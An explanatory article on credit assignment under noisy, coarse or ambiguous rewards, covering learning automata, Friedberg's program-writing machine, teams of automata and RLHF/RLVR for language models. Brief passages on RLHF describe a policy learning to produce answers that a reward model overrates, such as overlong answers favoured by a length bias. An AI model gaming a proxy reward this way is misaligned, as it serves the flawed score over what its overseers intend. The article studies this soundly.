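# Credit assignment under noisy or ambiguous rewards, from learning automata to RLHF

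## What credit assignment is and what can be wrong with a reward

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each of many choices or parameters contributed to a reward or penalty, and changing each one accordingly. It comes up in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to make good ratings more likely. The program receives a single number whether it has a dozen adjustable parameters or, like a large language model, hundreds of billions.

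That number is an evaluation, not an instruction. In supervised learning, the other main way to train a program, every example comes with the right answer, which the program can compare with its own output. A reward can be given without knowing the right answer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to a film critic's rating. The critic may be dissatisfied without any idea of what the film should have been, and may even go by other viewers' reactions without having seen it. This is useful because people can often rate what they could not have produced. But the studio can't tell from a rating of two stars out of five whether to replace the script or the lead actor.

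### Temporal and structural credit

Suppose a guest eats a three-course dinner and leaves a one-star rating. To decide what to change, the cooks have to work out whether the soup, the fish or the dessert was at fault. This is a problem of temporal credit, which means credit divided among successive choices. If it was the fish, one cook bought it, another made the sauce and a third cooked it. Dividing the blame among them is a problem of structural credit, or credit divided among the units that jointly produced one output.

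Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, takes the two names from Sutton (1984) and notes that Waterman had drawn the same distinction in 1970. In his example, a learner that loses a game of chess must trace the loss to particular moves, and then trace each bad move to the parts of the program that helped choose it. He thought the structural problem had held back the training of multilayer networks, because a change in one layer can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another.

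A language model faces both problems at once. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If a person marks a 500-token answer as bad, temporal credit assignment means working out which tokens made it bad. The same network produced every token, and structural credit assignment means working out which of its parameters to change, and in which direction. A single number helps little here, as an example from a University of Wisconsin page, *Reinforcement Learning*, shows. A program may recognise its situation correctly but choose the wrong response, or it may misread the situation and respond sensibly to what it perceived. Both errors receive the same penalty, but the first requires changing the parameters that choose the response, and the second requires changing those that perceive the situation.

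### Minsky's million decisions

The name "credit assignment" goes back to 1961, when Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, considered a complex task, such as winning a game of chess, that involves one million decisions. He asked whether each decision could be given one-millionth of the credit. He answered that this works in certain special situations, where the connections that the reward strengthens are "to a sufficient degree independent", but that machines of this kind are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

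An example with two switches shows why independence matters. Suppose the shared reward is one point for each switch that is up. Whatever the other switch does, "up" earns more than "down" on average, so each switch can learn from the total, and the other's contribution is only noise. Now suppose the reward comes whenever both switches are in the same position. As long as each is up half the time at random, "up" and "down" each earn the reward in half the trials on average. Neither switch can learn anything from its own record, even though the pair would always earn the reward if both stayed up or both stayed down.

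Minsky expected the problem to be worst where decisions form hierarchies. He wrote that steps small enough for learning to converge would lead to "fantastic" running times there. As a warning, he cited Friedberg's program-writing machine, which rewarded single instructions and did worse than chance.

He also quoted Allen Newell, who found it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose or draw'" to allow any learning in the time available. A result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A beginner who loses 99 games in 100 gets only about 0.08 bits a game, because nearly every result is predictable. Newell's remedy was to break the game into goals and subgoals and reinforce the rule that proposed each subgoal the program achieved, so that one game would provide many results to learn from. Minsky agreed completely, and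 also wanted a graded series of training problems. The only alternatives he saw to such a series were "advanced resources, given initially", and exploration on the scale of organic evolution.

Newell's doubt is about speed. A learner that gets a fraction of a bit per game can still learn if it plays enough games, and computers now play a great many. Barto recalls that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, came near the level of the best human players after more than a million games against itself. But TD-Gammon also learned to predict the outcome from each position, which gave it something to learn from at every move, so its success doesn't settle whether the result of each game would have been enough by itself. Language models provide a cleaner test, but describing it takes a few more terms.

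### Policies and gradients

A policy is a probability distribution over the actions available to the learner in its current situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens. The model's parameters determine the probabilities. The model draws one token, appends it to the text, then computes new probabilities and draws again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response had a probability of 0.36. Training can therefore make a response more or less likely only by changing the parameters, which changes the probabilities of the response's tokens.

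The gradient of a quantity that depends on the learner's parameters, such as the average reward, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the quantity changes when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. To increase the quantity as steeply as possible, the learner moves every parameter by a small amount in proportion to its entry. Minsky called this method hill-climbing and valued it because the effort of finding the direction by trial grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But he expected mostly flat regions in hard problems, where a small step doesn't change the quantity.

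A gradient addresses the structural problem by giving every parameter its own entry, but getting one is difficult. A language model's policy has an exact formula, which we can differentiate. We have no such formula for the rater's taste, so we can only estimate from samples how the average rating depends on the model's parameters.

### Where a language model's rewards come from

Language models are first trained without rewards. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting model has learned a good deal but answers badly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. In the next stage, supervised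 fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Every token has its own target in both stages, so there is no temporal credit to divide.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not use those targets. It starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of their examples, taken from a public collection of such judgments, somebody asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second.

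The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has made way for a single number, the score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer doesn't change the predictions, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

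In the last stage, the model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that moves far enough from that model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

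Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer method, replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks the response as correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. This removes the comparisons and the need to guess at human taste, but it doesn't make the feedback finer. Responses have also grown longer, so each mark tends to cover more tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that a typical response in early RLHF had about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, averages about 23,000 on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000.

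The common algorithms still give every token of a response the same credit, or in Minsky's terms, an equal share. Whether that share is the whole verdict or one-millionth of it changes only the size of the step. This works, at least up to a point. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from verdicts of correct or incorrect, which carry at most one bit per response, so Newell's doubt was too strong as a general claim. The success is probably due in part to an exception Minsky allowed for, in which the learner is given advanced resources initially. A pre-trained model is such a resource. It already solves some of the problems some of the time, so training can select among fairly competent attempts and does not have to build competence from nothing. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that holds up for shorter responses but fails in agents, where one wrong tool call at the third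 turn means that dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

### Coarse, random and patterned defects

The failure Zhang describes can occur even when every verdict is true. The agent did fail at its task, but the feedback is coarse, with one number covering many choices. Verdicts can also be false, and then how the errors are distributed matters a great deal.

Some errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response was truly good. An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes such errors. Two equally good answers are equally likely to be misjudged, so the policy cannot learn to cause the errors. As long as verdicts are right more often than wrong, better answers still receive more reward on average, though learning takes more trials. Minsky thought that one could usually regard the complications of noise as "mere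 annoyances, however irritating they may be". This seems about right for random errors, though the number of extra trials can be large.

Some reward errors are systematic, meaning that they vary with a feature of the prompt or the response, such as the response's length. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers, and each round of training then makes the error more frequent. Barto recalls Norbert Wiener's use of the old story of the monkey's paw, which grants its owners what they ask for rather than what they intend.

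A reward can also be ambiguous without being wrong. The preferred answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The person could have preferred it for any of these reasons, and thousands more comparisons will not separate them unless some include, say, a short correct answer. Human feedback combines all of these problems. Liu and colleagues describe it as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. Pooling two annotators' answers can make a difference in taste look like random error.

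Zhang proves that ambiguity can extend even to the sign of the credit. In the example, an agent's action matches a hidden condition of its environment in every recorded case, and the agent receives the full reward every time. This record is equally consistent with one action being half a point better than the other on average and with it being half a point worse. More data of the same kind cannot settle which is true. An agent that chose its actions by its own random draw would avoid this problem, because the draw would be independent of the hidden condition.

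More trials help against random error, and finer credit helps when the reward is too coarse. Neither alone corrects systematic error, and finer credit usually has to come from another model or program that makes its own errors. Whether a reward can suffice without identifying which parameters were at fault depends on how independent the parameters' contributions are, how many trials the learner can run, and whether the policy can influence the errors.

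## How a single learning automaton handles random rewards and penalties

A learning automaton is the simplest learner that can cope with false rewards and penalties. On each trial, it chooses one action from a short list, with no situation to perceive. It keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it after each reward or penalty. Because each reward or penalty follows a single choice, there is no credit to divide, so any difficulty comes from the feedback itself.

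Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, compare the automaton to a student who repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question. The teacher responds partly at random, so any answer may be called right or wrong. The student can still learn the correct answer because the teacher rejects it less often than any other.

In the theory, the teacher is the environment, and an action's penalty probability is the chance that the environment penalizes it. The automaton isn't given these probabilities. If they never change, the environment is stationary. If two actions have penalty probabilities c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.4, action 1 is better, although it still draws a penalty one time in five.

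Now suppose that a faulty wire reverses 20% of the verdicts at random. The penalty probability becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for action 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for action 2. The automaton gets statistically the same feedback as it would from a working wire in an environment with penalty probabilities of 0.32 and 0.44. In general, if the wire reverses a share f of the verdicts, a penalty probability c becomes f + (1 − 2f)c. The gap between the two actions' penalty probabilities is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so here it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12. The better action still has the lower penalty probability as long as f is below one half.

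In *Stochastic Learning Automata*, Ünsal compares an automaton with one that always chooses at random with equal probabilities. In the example, the random automaton draws a penalty in 30% of trials. An automaton is expedient if its average penalty ends up below that figure. This is a weak standard, since a penalty rate of 29.9% would meet it. An automaton is optimal if its average penalty reaches the lowest possible figure, which is 20% in the example. ε-optimality falls between the two (ε, epsilon, stands for a small number). An automaton is ε-optimal if its designer can bring the average penalty as close to the minimum as desired by setting the parameters, usually by making the steps small.

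### Tsetlin's automaton

In the 1960s, the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied an early design that uses a counter instead of probabilities. Its rules never change, so the literature calls it a fixed-structure automaton. It has 2N states in a row and takes action 1 in the left half and action 2 in the right half. A reward moves it one state away from the middle, or leaves it in place if it is already at the end. A penalty moves it one state towards the middle, or across to the other action if it is in the innermost state. With N = 1, it repeats an action after a reward and switches after a penalty. With a larger N, it needs a run of penalties before it switches.

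We can work out how often the automaton takes each action from the fact that, over a long run, it crosses between any two neighbouring states equally often in both directions. Each state therefore gets (1 − c)/c times as many visits as its inner neighbour, where c is the penalty probability of the action on that side. In the example this ratio is 4 on the side of action 1 and 1.5 on the side of action 2, so adding states to both sides increases the share of trials in which the automaton takes action 1, the better action. That share is 67% with N = 1, 80% with N = 2 and 98% with N = 5. The faulty wire lowers the ratios to about 2.1 and 1.3, and the share for N = 5 falls to 86%. Doubling the depth to N = 10 brings it back to 98%.

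More depth doesn't always help. If the penalty probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, both ratios are below 1. Penalties drive the automaton back to the middle whichever action it takes, and it rarely visits the outer states. It then chooses the better action at most 75% of the time, however large N is. This is why Tsetlin's automaton is ε-optimal only when the best action earns a reward more than half the time, as Xuan Zhang, Granmo and colleagues (2014) note in *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms*. Krinsky's automaton removes this restriction by giving rewards more weight. Any reward sends it straight to the outermost state, so only N penalties in a row can make it switch. The behavior of the linear schemes also depends on how much weight penalties get.

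### Three linear schemes

Let p be the probability of action 1, so that action 2 has probability 1 − p. The linear schemes change p as follows, where a and b are step sizes between 0 and 1:

| Action taken | New p after a reward | New p after a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | p + a(1 − p) | p − bp |
| Action 2 | p − ap | p + b(1 − p) |

A reward moves the probability of repeating the action a fraction a of the way to 1, and a penalty moves it a fraction b of the way to 0. If a = b = 0.1 and the probability p of choosing action 1 is 0.5, a reward for action 1 raises p to 0.55, while a penalty would lower it from 0.5 to 0.45.

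The symmetric reward-penalty scheme sets b equal to a. The reward-inaction scheme sets b to zero, so nothing changes after a penalty. The reward-ε-penalty scheme sets b to a positive value much smaller than a.

To find how p moves on average, we multiply each of the four changes by its probability and add them up. For instance, the automaton takes action 1 and receives a reward with probability p(1 − c1), and p then grows by a(1 − p). The sum simplifies to

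average change in p = a·p(1 − p)(c2 − c1) + b·[c2(1 − p)² − c1·p²].

When action 1 is better, the part that comes from rewards is never negative. The part from penalties is positive while p is small but turns negative as p grows, because an automaton that nearly always takes the better action gets nearly all its penalties from that action.

### Where reward-penalty settles

With b = a, the squares cancel and the average change becomes a·[c2(1 − p) − c1·p]. It is zero at

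p = c2/(c1 + c2).

In the example this is 0.4/0.6, so the automaton chooses the better action two-thirds of the time. At this probability, both actions produce the same number of penalties per trial on average, because 2/3 × 0.2 equals 1/3 × 0.4. The probability p fluctuates from trial to trial, but its average approaches 2/3 from any starting point. A smaller step reduces the fluctuations without changing the average they settle around.

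With the faulty wire, the same formula gives 0.44/0.76, or about 0.58. More trials can't improve this, because 0.58 is the scheme's long-run value.

Oommen and Thathachar (1985), in *Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean*, derive the result for any number of actions. Each action's average probability tends to a value inversely proportional to its penalty probability c. The average penalty then equals the harmonic mean of the penalty probabilities, which is below their ordinary mean unless they are all equal. The scheme is therefore expedient in every stationary environment, but the gain can be modest. In the example, the average penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.267, a third of the way to the minimum of 0.2. In one of their test environments, with five actions and a best penalty probability of 0.2, the automaton would choose the best action only about two times in five.

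The trouble is that when p is near 1, a penalty moves it much further than a reward does. At p = 0.9, a reward for action 1 adds 0.1a, while a penalty subtracts 0.9a, so it takes nine rewards to make up for one penalty. Oommen and Christensen (1987), in *E-Optimal Discretized Linear Reward-Penalty Learning Automata*, avoid this by restricting p to evenly spaced values, so that a reward and a penalty move it equally far. They prove that this version is ε-optimal whenever the smallest penalty probability is below 0.5, the same condition that Tsetlin's automaton needs.

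### Reward-inaction and the wrong action

With b = 0 only the first part of the average change remains:

average change in p = a·p(1 − p)(c2 − c1).

This drift is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so p cannot settle at an intermediate value. The faulty wire reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.12, which cuts the drift to 60% without changing its direction. If p followed its average path exactly, a step size of a = 0.01 would take it from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 2,300 trials with correct verdicts and about 3,800 with the faulty wire. Random errors therefore change where reward-penalty ends up, but for reward-inaction they mainly change the speed. The same factor, 1 − 2f, also describes the effect of random errors in language-model training.

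But p doesn't follow its average path. If the automaton happens to take action 2 several times early on and receives rewards for it, action 1 becomes rare, and further rewards for action 2 can make it vanish. Both p = 0 and p = 1 are absorbing, meaning that an automaton that reaches them stays there, since it can't receive a reward for an action that it never takes. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, prove that with a constant step the automaton locks onto the worse action with a probability of at least

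(1 − x)^(1/(a(1 − c2))),

where x is the starting value of p. This is a bound on the chance that the automaton never tries the better action at all. For x = 0.5 and a very large step of a = 0.5, it comes to about 10% in the example. For a = 0.1 it is only about one in 100,000, but most failures happen after the automaton has tried the better action a few times, so the actual risk is much higher. We can estimate it by replacing the steps with a continuous random motion of the same mean and variance. This gives a risk of roughly 6% for a = 0.1, which rises to about 13% with the faulty wire. For a = 0.01 the risk is below one in a million in both cases.

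So flipped verdicts reduce accuracy if the designer keeps the same step size. Bringing the risk back to 6% requires a step about a third smaller. Because the drift is also weaker, learning then takes about two and a half times as long as with correct verdicts. Narendra and Thathachar call this "the classical problem of speed versus accuracy".

Early researchers overlooked the risk. Shapiro and Narendra, who introduced reward-inaction to engineering, reported it as optimal. They argued that the average of p must tend to 1 because it rises at every trial and can't exceed 1. But if 6% of runs end at 0 and the rest at 1, the average rises only towards 0.94. Narendra and Thathachar corrected the claim to ε-optimality, since the designer can make the risk as small as desired by shrinking the step.

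Shrinking the step during learning can remove the risk of locking onto the worse action. Lamberton and colleagues prove that a step of 1/(n + 1) at trial n does this for the two-action automaton, whatever the reward probabilities. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, leave some risk. However, learning with the 1/(n + 1) step is extremely slow. *How fast is the bandit?* reports that the probability of the worse action falls in proportion to n^−(c2 − c1). If c2 − c1 is 0.2, reducing that probability tenfold takes 100,000 times as many trials. In the faulty wire example, the difference is 0.12 and the factor is about 200 million. Larger steps converge faster, but if they are too large, the automaton can lock onto the worse action.

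### What penalties are good for

Ignoring penalties helps because the better action draws them too. Once an automaton has found that action, acting on most of its penalties makes the action less likely. Ignoring rewards instead does worse than reward-penalty. With a = 0 and a small b, p settles where c2(1 − p)² equals c1·p², which is about 0.59 in the example. *Absorbing and Ergodic Discretized Two Action Learning Automata* (Oommen, 1985) proves that a version of this inaction-penalty scheme in which p takes only finitely many values is expedient, whereas the corresponding version of reward-inaction is ε-optimal.

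But penalties also keep the automaton trying both actions. Suppose the two actions swap their penalty probabilities after 10,000 trials. By then, a reward-inaction automaton with a = 0.01 has, on its average path, reduced the probability of choosing action 2 to about two in a billion, so in practice it will never switch to action 2, even though that action is now better. Even if action 1 now drew a penalty every time, p would not change, because the scheme makes no change after a penalty.

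Under symmetric reward-penalty with the same step, the average of p moves 0.6% of the remaining distance to its new value at each trial, so it gets halfway in about 115 trials, no matter how long the old conditions lasted. A scheme like this, whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on its starting point, is called ergodic, and Oommen and Thathachar say ergodic automata learn extremely well in environments that change over time. The automaton adapts quickly, but even after adapting it chooses the better action only two times in three. Which scheme is better in a changing environment depends on how often the environment changes, and Narendra and Thathachar considered the general question unsettled.

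Reward-ε-penalty is a compromise that uses small penalties to push p away from 0 and 1, so the automaton can't stay locked onto either action. When p is near 1, these penalties lower it only slightly. If b is much smaller than a, the automaton still chooses the worse action with a probability of about (b/a)·c1/(c2 − c1). In the example, p settles at about 0.95 when b = a/20. The faulty wire lowers this to 0.88 because it adds penalties to action 1 and narrows the gap between c1 and c2, but a smaller b can raise p again. Xuan Zhang and colleagues list both this scheme and reward-inaction as ε-optimal in all stationary environments.

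The long-run shares of the better action in the example are as follows. Those for inaction-penalty and reward-ε-penalty hold for small steps.

| Scheme | Correct verdicts | 20% of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction-penalty | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Symmetric reward-penalty | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Tsetlin's automaton, N = 5 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Reward-ε-penalty, b = a/20 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Reward-inaction | 1, unless it locks onto action 2 | 1, unless it locks onto action 2 |

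A designer can also shrink the penalties over time. In *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2015) measure performance by regret, the number of rewards lost compared with always choosing the better action. An automaton that has locked onto the worse action loses 0.2 rewards per trial forever, so the average regret of reward-inaction grows in proportion to the number of trials, n. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane shrink the reward step as 1/√n, and set the penalty step to the reward step times another factor that shrinks as 1/√n. Regret then grows only as √n, provided the worse action's reward probability stays below some limit short of 1. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than this across all environments.

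The proviso is needed because an action that almost always succeeds produces too few penalties to move the automaton away from it. Gadat and colleagues remove the proviso by also applying the small penalty after some of the rewards. These false penalties work because they are small and fall on whichever action the automaton is taking, which keeps it from settling too early. The proven bound is loose. It allows about 4,400 lost rewards after 10,000 trials, while the worst case in their simulations was about 90.

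### Pursuit algorithms

All these schemes use each verdict once and then discard it. An automaton that has tried action 1 a thousand times retains only the current value of p, in which the latest verdicts count most. Estimator algorithms also keep a record of how each action has performed. Thathachar and Sastry introduced the best-known kind, the pursuit algorithm. Martin and Tilak (2011), in *On ε-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm*, set out a version that starts by trying every action a few times and then repeats these steps:

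1. Draw an action according to the current probabilities and observe the reward or penalty.
2. Update that action's reward average, which is the share of its trials that earned a reward.
3. Find the action with the highest reward average so far.
4. Move all the probabilities a small fraction of the way towards always choosing that action.

In the pursuit algorithm, the action that gains probability need not be the one the automaton just tried. Suppose action 2 is rewarded by chance. Reward-inaction immediately makes action 2 more likely. The pursuit algorithm raises action 2's average a little, but if action 1 still has the higher average, action 1 gains the probability. Action 1 also gains probability after a penalty, unless the penalty drops its average below action 2's.

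Martin and Tilak cite 1985 simulations by Thathachar and Sastry in which an estimator algorithm needed roughly 87% fewer trials than a direct scheme to reach the same precision. Random errors still slow learning. The faulty wire changes the true reward averages from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.68 and 0.56. Their order stays the same, but telling them apart with the same reliability takes about three times as many trials of each action.

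The algorithm's weakness is its reliance on early results. If action 1 has bad luck in its first few trials, the algorithm shifts probability to action 2, tries action 1 less often and so is slow to correct the bad average. A smaller step gives the averages more time to improve. In *A Parameter-Free Learning Automaton Scheme*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of smaller steps in one pursuit scheme. As they made the steps finer, the number of trials grew almost linearly, but accuracy grew only logarithmically. They also point out that finding a good setting by trial and error takes additional trials, which may be impractical when each trial is, say, part of a drug test.

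One remedy is to rank actions by an upper estimate of their reward probability, which raises the estimate most for actions with few trials. The algorithms in *The Design of Absorbing Bayesian Pursuit Algorithms*, by Xuan Zhang, Oommen and Granmo, use the value that the true probability has a 95% chance of not exceeding, given the record so far. An action with one reward in two trials gets an estimate of about 0.86, while one with 120 rewards in 200 trials gets about 0.66. The algorithm pursues the first action, despite its lower average, until more trials have narrowed the uncertainty. Zhang, Oommen and Granmo, who designed these algorithms, call them arguably the fastest and most accurate learning automata in the literature.

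Martin and Tilak identified a decades-old mistake in the proofs that pursuit algorithms converge. The proofs showed that the best action very probably has the highest average at any one sufficiently late trial, but then assumed that it very probably keeps the highest average throughout all late trials. The second claim is much stronger, since an error with an independent 1% chance of occurring at each trial is almost certain to occur at least once in 1,000 trials. The proofs needed the stronger claim because they relied on a steady rise in the best action's probability, which a single lapse in the ranking interrupts.

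Martin and Tilak repaired the proof for a step that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the trial number, although in practice people usually keep the step fixed. Xuan Zhang and colleagues, including Oommen, who had written several of the faulty proofs, accepted the correction and changed the algorithm so that once an action's probability passes a threshold close to 1, the automaton stops learning and always chooses that action. This let them prove ε-optimality with a fixed step, because they only had to show that the best action's probability rises on average, not at every trial. However, an automaton that has stopped learning can't adapt to a changing environment, and they describe convergence in such environments as unproven even for the ordinary pursuit algorithm. The error in the proofs didn't affect the gains in speed found in simulations.

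Reward averages are most useful when an action's expected reward stays the same from one trial to the next. If several automata share one reward, a change in one automaton's behaviour can make the others' averages out of date.

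## Many learners that share one reward

When several learners share one reward, that reward depends on what all of them did. The other learners' choices add noise to the reward each one learns from, and this noise changes as the others learn. In one early test, a machine that learned this way did worse than random guessing, but later systems learned well from the same kind of shared reward.

### Friedberg's program-writing machine

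In 1958, Friedberg proposed a machine that would improve its own programs by trial and error. Each program had 64 instructions and ran on Herman, a very simple imaginary computer that he simulated on an IBM 704. The tasks were also simple. In one, the program had to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and store the result at a given memory location.

The only feedback was whether the program had succeeded. Each success counted in favour of every instruction in the program, at the location where it appeared. For each location, the machine then tended to use the instruction that had most often been part of a successful program. The 64 locations therefore learned more or less separately, from feedback on the whole program.

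The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the computer learned from experience, but Friedberg claimed only "limited success". Minsky wrote that the machine did learn some extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. A task made up of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, because the chances multiply. If one random program in 300,000 does the first half and one in 300,000 the second, only one in 90 billion does both.

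The scores helped so little because an instruction is rarely good or bad by itself. Suppose a task needs four particular instructions, and each appears in its proper location in one trial out of 100. The right instruction in one location does better than a wrong one only when the other three are also in place, which happens once in a million trials. When a trial does succeed, the other 60 instructions get the same credit as the four that mattered.

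This explains why the machine did no better than chance, but not why it did so much worse. One cause was that it changed only one instruction at a time. If a program fails, replacing one of its 64 instructions nearly always gives another program that fails in the same way, whereas a fresh random program is a new attempt. Minsky expected hard problems to have flat regions where small steps achieve little, and he called this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills.

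In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the design by changing how the machine generated programs and reinforced instructions, and by priming it with some useful instructions. By Minsky's account, the machine improved but still did a little worse than chance. Machines they ran without the scoring mechanism generally did worse, so they concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn.

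Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement might only have made the search more random, with larger steps, bringing its performance closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before crediting the learning mechanism.

The two sides used different comparisons. Running the machine with and without scores is a reasonable test of whether the scores contain any information, as long as they don't also change the size of the steps. But a machine that does worse than random drawing isn't a useful learner even if its scores contain some information, so Minsky's standard seems the right one for the larger claim. The clearest success in the second paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, and Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement. He thought credit for a working program could go only to groups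 of instructions that work together, such as subroutines.

### Teams of automata

The simplest case of a shared reward is a game with a common payoff. Several learning automata each choose an action without knowing what the others chose. The combination of actions determines the probability of a reward, and all the automata receive the same reward or penalty.

Take two automata with two actions each, A and B, and these reward probabilities:

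| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First chooses B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both use the reward-inaction scheme, which ignores penalties. Let p be the first automaton's probability of choosing A, and q the second's. When the first automaton chooses A, the chance of a reward is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.7q. When it chooses B, the chance is 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.4q. The rule for a single automaton then gives

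average change in p = a·p(1 − p)(1.1q − 0.4),

where a is the step size. The same formula with p and q exchanged holds for the second automaton.

So A is the better choice for one automaton only if the other chooses it with a probability above 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. If both start with a 0.5 probability of choosing A, A earns a reward 55% of the time and B 40%, so both move towards A. With a = 0.01, their average path reaches a 0.99 probability of choosing A in about 1,000 trials. If both start at 0.3, A earns a reward 41% of the time and B 48%, so both move towards B and have almost stopped trying A after about 1,500 trials. They end up with a reward probability of 0.6, when both choosing A would give 0.9. Neither can improve this alone, because switching to A while the other stayed with B would lower the reward probability to 0.2.

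When the two automata start at different values, one can influence where the other ends up. For example, if one starts at 0.5, the pair's average path leads to A as long as the other starts above about 0.24.

*Networks of Learning Automata* (Thathachar and Sastry, 2004) gives the general result. If the steps are small enough, a team of reward-inaction automata very probably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint choice that no single member could improve by changing its own action. In a table like the one above, this is an entry that is the highest in both its row and its column. It may not be the highest in the whole table, and which equilibrium the team reaches depends on where it starts and on chance.

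False verdicts don't move the boundary between the two outcomes. If a faulty wire reverses 20% of the verdicts, the reward probabilities become 0.74, 0.56 and 0.32. Action A is now rewarded with probability 0.32 + 0.42q and B with probability 0.56 − 0.24q, which are still equal at q = 0.36. The errors slow the average path to 60% of its original speed, as they do for one automaton. For the same step size, they also make the team's actual path more erratic, so a team that starts near the boundary is more likely to end up on the wrong side.

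The theorem also qualifies the example of two switches that earn a reward whenever they are in the same position. Neither can learn while each is up exactly half the time, but this balance is unstable. If both happen to be up and receive a reward, a step of 0.1 raises each switch's probability of being up to 0.55. "Up" then earns a reward in 55% of trials and "down" in 45%. Further rewards tend to widen the gap until the switches settle on one position. Learners that depend on each other can therefore learn from a shared reward, provided that something upsets the initial balance.

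### The associative reward-penalty unit

The automata in these games receive no input, so they can only learn one fixed joint choice. To learn a rule such as "do A when the light is on and B when it is off", a learner needs different action probabilities for each situation. In 1985, Barto and P. Anandan introduced such a learner, the associative reward-penalty (A_R-P) unit. It combines a learning automaton with the kind of simple artificial neuron that researchers were already training to classify patterns.

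The unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more likely the unit is to produce the output 1 instead of 0. Let π be the probability of a 1, y the output that the unit actually produced, and x one of the inputs. The weight on that input changes as follows:

- after a reward, by ρ(y − π)x;
- after a penalty, by λρ(1 − y − π)x.

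Here ρ is the step size, and λ scales the update after a penalty relative to the update after a reward. Suppose x is 1, π is 0.7 and the unit produces a 1. A reward then raises the weight by 0.3ρ, making the same output more likely for this input. A penalty lowers it by 0.7λρ, making the opposite output more likely. If λ is zero, the unit ignores penalties, like a reward-inaction automaton. If the input never changes, the unit reduces to a learning automaton.

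Barto and Anandan proved that a single unit is ε-optimal for every input pattern, meaning its performance can come as close to the best possible as desired. The proof holds for any reward probabilities but requires the input patterns to be linearly independent, so that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Without this condition, changing the weights for one pattern may unavoidably change the response to another.

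The rule has to work for any reward probabilities because a unit's reward also depends on what the other units in the network do. The units that produce the network's output are its visible units, and the rest are hidden. A hidden unit may get a reward in most trials whatever it does because the other units are doing well, or a penalty in most trials because they are doing badly. A penalty for one output is then no evidence that the other output would have been better. Barto and Anderson (1985), in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, point out that this is true even when the network's task is deterministic, because the other units behave randomly and change as they learn.

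The idea of building networks from reward-driven parts was by then more than 30 years old. Barto and Anderson mention a machine that Minsky built in 1951 and networks that Farley and Clark simulated in 1954, which solved some simple discrimination tasks. Barto and Anderson added tests of whether units could learn to cooperate.

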